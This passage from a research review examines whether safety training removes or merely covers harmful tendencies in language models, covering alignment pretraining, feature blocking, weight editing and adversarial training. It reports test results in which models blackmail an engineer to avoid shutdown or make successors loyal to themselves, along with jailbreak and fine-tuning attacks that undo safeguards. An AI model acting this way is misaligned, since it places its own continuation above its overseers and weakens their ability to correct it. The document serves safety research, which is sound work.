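Filtering probably could not remove a bad character in the same way. Maini and colleagues trained models on text without toxic material, and after safety training these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked those models with fine-tuning, filtering gave no consistent protection. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while toxicity or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. A model could learn what cruelty is from ordinary novels, for example.

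### Changing what models read about AI

A developer can also add good examples to pretraining instead of removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues built models of the same size as O'Brien's for about $35,000 each. They trained some on ordinary web text, some on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, and others on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. They then gave all the models the same safety training.

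In the test, each model had to choose between a good and a bad action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
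| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points before safety training and 21.7 points afterwards, so about three fifths of the effect remained. On 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate before safety training fell from 40 to 6 percent. The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions, though all the questions had the same two-choice form.

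The effect also survived further harmless training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' rates stayed close to where safety training had left them. That counts against the idea that models spring back toward their pretrained behavior, at least under this kind of training. But the added documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned them on narrow sets of bad examples. The documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Because pretraining is expensive, the team did only one run of each kind.

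Adding the good documents probably doesn't remove the tendency, because those models were still trained on everything the ordinary model was trained on. They learned a strong expectation that an AI assistant behaves well, alongside whatever they learned about assistants that don't. Cutting discussion of AI from the training data is closer to removal, and after safety training it made only 4 points of difference.

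### Teaching reasons during safety training

Developers more often try to change a model after pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier AI models had sometimes taken drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary, the behavior came from the pretrained model and not from badly chosen rewards. The usual safety training consisted of chats and did not cover models using tools to carry out tasks. It seems not to have changed the tendency because the tendency never appeared in the answers being corrected.

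Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent. When the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3 percent. About 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens modeled on the test. In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only comments on it, so the model had to apply what it learned from advising others to its own conduct.

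According to an Anthropic text quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. A perfect score is weak evidence that the tendency is gone when the developer knows the test so well. A more informative result comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

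All these results come from testing models in unfamiliar situations without changing their weights after training. They can't show whether the old tendency to blackmail is gone or whether better training has covered it in more situations. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning both kinds of model on examples of an AI protecting itself and counting how many examples it takes before each blackmails someone again.

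*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a similar design, training a model's character and then rewarding it for misbehaving. Some side effects appeared before the second step. The character-trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 percent of requests disguised as mathematics problems, compared with 8.1 percent for the original. But on the usual test questions for emergent misalignment, subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0 percent to 32.5 percent in a model trained on bare rules and 40.5 percent in one trained on rules with the values behind them, so teaching the values did not make the model safer by this measure. The count includes answers that were only politically sensitive, and none of the models was egregiously misaligned.

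### Training with disturbed weights

Another approach is to leave the tendency in place and make the cover stronger. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss $f$ at the model's current weights $\theta$ and takes no account of what happens nearby. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short final stage of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope by trying out random disturbances $v$ of the weights in both directions:

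$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the disturbance. Averaged over many disturbances, these steps reduce the loss across a whole neighborhood of weights instead of at one point. The quantity they are meant to improve is the average rise in the loss when someone adds random noise of size $\rho$:

$$R_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta)$$

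For small $\rho$ this is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures, so a model is better buffered where the loss is flatter. In Waddington's picture, by contrast, steep walls protect the ball by pushing it back. Nothing pushes a finished model's weights back after someone disturbs them, so the only protection is for the disturbance to change the loss less.

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary extra safety training, then applied the zeroth-order stage to the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding. The table shows the percentage of requests in a standard test that led to harmful answers.

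| Version | Undisturbed | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Noise added to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| After ordinary extra training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| After the zeroth-order stage | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training, but there is some sign of better buffering. On the log-odds scale, rounding both weights and activations shifted the original model by 1.1, the model with ordinary extra training by 0.9 and the final model by 0.6. The shift was also smaller after the final stage under two other ways of scoring the answers. Liu and colleagues compared ten zeroth-order steps with ten more ordinary steps, and the zeroth-order steps left fewer harmful answers under each disturbance, so the gain does not come only from longer training.

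The final stage added about 13 percent to the training time and hardly changed the model's ability to predict text, though the ordinary safety training before it had somewhat reduced that ability. The stresses were rounding and random noise, and resistance to those is weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

### Blocking a tendency as it forms

When the stress is fine-tuning on bad examples, a developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to stop the bad character from spreading. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 internal features that could make Llama-3.1-8B misaligned when they strengthened them, or make a misaligned copy behave better when they reversed the change. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice with an added penalty. For features that rise with misalignment, the training loss is

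$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A matching term covers features that fall. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning pushes a feature in the bad direction, so the model remains free to change in other ways.

At the strongest settings, this cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent. At one fairly strong setting, averaged over six kinds of bad advice, misalignment fell by 93 percent, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the model's success at the trained task fell by about 4 percent. Features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found using financial advice also worked for the other subjects. Stronger penalties produced more incoherent answers. With financial advice alone, the strongest penalty lowered misalignment from 40 to 2.8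 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent.

These figures come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether later layers had learned to work around the blocked features, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they restored the original model's activations at the blocked layer as the model generated each word. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment. Blocking these too kept misalignment lower, so it had apparently returned through other features in the same layer.

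Every pass showed the model the bad examples again, which could have created the misalignment anew, so its return is not evidence that the penalty had hidden a tendency. To test for a hidden tendency, researchers would have to stop training on the bad examples while misalignment was still low, remove the penalty and apply a harmless stress. They would also need a control model trained with the same penalty on good advice.

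When Nadaf completely removed the persona subspace from the model's activations, he found no such return in a second pass, but that model had never learned the bad advice. He cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which a seemingly gentler method, steering a model away from the persona during fine-tuning, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering.

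*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that train themselves on problems they invent. The idea is borrowed from developmental biology, and the paper compares a small set of features behind refusal to the Hox genes, which lay out an animal's body and have changed little in hundreds of millions of years. Without protection, three models that had refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests refused only about 70 to 75 percent after 500 training steps. Holding fewer than 2 percent of the features steady preserved refusal much better, with little loss of ability. But the protected set is fixed, and BLOCK-EM, which also used a fixed set of features, failed under longer training.

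### Editing the weights afterwards

Nadaf also tried to remove the misaligned disposition from finished models by editing their weights, but three attempts failed. In one, he tried to separate the disposition from the ability to write as a bad character. The edit reduced the ability more than the disposition, though the test was too weak to support a strong conclusion. In another, he subtracted the persona's share of the changes from harmful fine-tuning. That share was 0.3 percent of the total, and removing it did not selectively reduce the misalignment.

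The last attempt included a test to distinguish removal from suppression. Nadaf edited the weights that write into the model's activations to try to stop them from writing along the persona directions. He then added those directions back at increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, it should have taken a greater strength than before to make the model prefer misaligned answers. It took the same strength, and that preference rose slightly faster as the strength increased. When he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97 percent of what he found lay inside the subspace he had meant to clear.

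Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but the test involved no further training that could have rebuilt it, so the edit more likely missed the weights that mattered. He found that the edited directions overlapped with the misaligned ones about as much as expected by chance, and that fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in a different set of weight directions. He did not edit that set after training, so his results don't show that removal is impossible. The dose test adds a signal from outside, so it mainly tests whether the rest of the model still responds to that signal and can't show whether the model has stopped producing it.

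Removing more of the tendency might make the model worse at legitimate tasks such as writing fiction. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from using the other set of directions, a measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But the model became much worse at portraying a capable villain on request. It scored 3.50 on that task, compared with 9.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.56 after fine-tuning with random directions blocked.

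Restoring good behavior is much easier than removing the source of bad behavior. *Q-realign* describes a method that changes only how a fine-tuned model is rounded, choosing the scales and limits that best separate its activations on harmful and harmless requests. On a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model, this took under 40 minutes on one graphics card and lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3 to 7.6 percent, while the score on a knowledge test fell by less than 1 point. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to have erased what fine-tuning taught the model, so it probably just covered the harmful tendency again.

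### Exposing a tendency in order to train it away

A stress that exposes harmful variants also lets selection remove them. Suppose every fly that carries a certain variant develops deformed wings after a heat shock. A breeder who heats the flies and breeds only from those with normal wings will eliminate the variant in one generation. Traits that depend on many genes are harder to eliminate. Waddington, for example, selected against missing crossveins but never eliminated the trait.

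The equivalent for a language model is to provoke the bad behavior during safety training and correct it. Latent adversarial training does this by disturbing a model's activations until it misbehaves, then training it to behave well despite the disturbance. O'Brien and colleagues added it to circuit breaking. The combination resisted some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but did about as well overall, and harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles still undid it. A related method called TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training. O'Brien and colleagues left it out because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. Two earlier studies had also found that it gave only limited resistance to real fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

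So far, exposing a hidden tendency has not let developers remove it from language models, as breeders can with flies. This may be because a breeder who discards a fly also discards its genes, while a training step keeps the same network and makes a small change that reduces the loss. That change may only block the route that the simulated attack used. Developers could imitate the breeder more closely by training many models, attacking all of them and keeping those in which the tendency returns most slowly. This would help only if the models differed in how much of the tendency they had kept, and models pretrained on the same text may not differ much.

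One result from pretraining does look like the biological idea. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining chose the bad action 26.9 percent of the time after safety training, compared with 34.9 percent for the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. But models trained on the same kind of documents only late in pretraining ended up worse than the ordinary model. The early-exposure model had also begun to improve before safety training, while it was still being trained on documents about misbehaving AI, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. If the result holds up in repeated runs, the next step would be to fine-tune both models on bad examples and see which one returns to bad behavior first.
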